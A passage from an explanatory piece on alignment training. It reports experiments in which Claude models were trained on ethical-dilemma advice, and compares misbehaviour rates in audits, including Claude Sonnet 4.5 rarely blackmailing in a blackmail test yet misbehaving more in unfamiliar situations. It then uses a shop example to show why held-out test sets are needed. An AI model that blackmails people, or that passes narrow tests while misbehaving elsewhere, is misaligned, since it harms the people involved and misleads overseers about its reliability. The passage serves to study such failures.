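A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution. This matched the best results on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without the final step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

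The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. The audits have gaps too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

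The shop would face the same problem if it decided to end the 45-day exception. It could train its model to refuse $80 kettles on day 40, and the model might then pass every test with a kettle but still approve a $300 coat on day 44. Someone outside the repair team should therefore keep a second set of requests with different goods, amounts, dates and wording. The team can use its own cases to check whether the training had an effect, but it needs the second set to check whether the exception is gone. If the repaired model fails the second set and the team trains on those failures, the shop will need a third set to test the model again.
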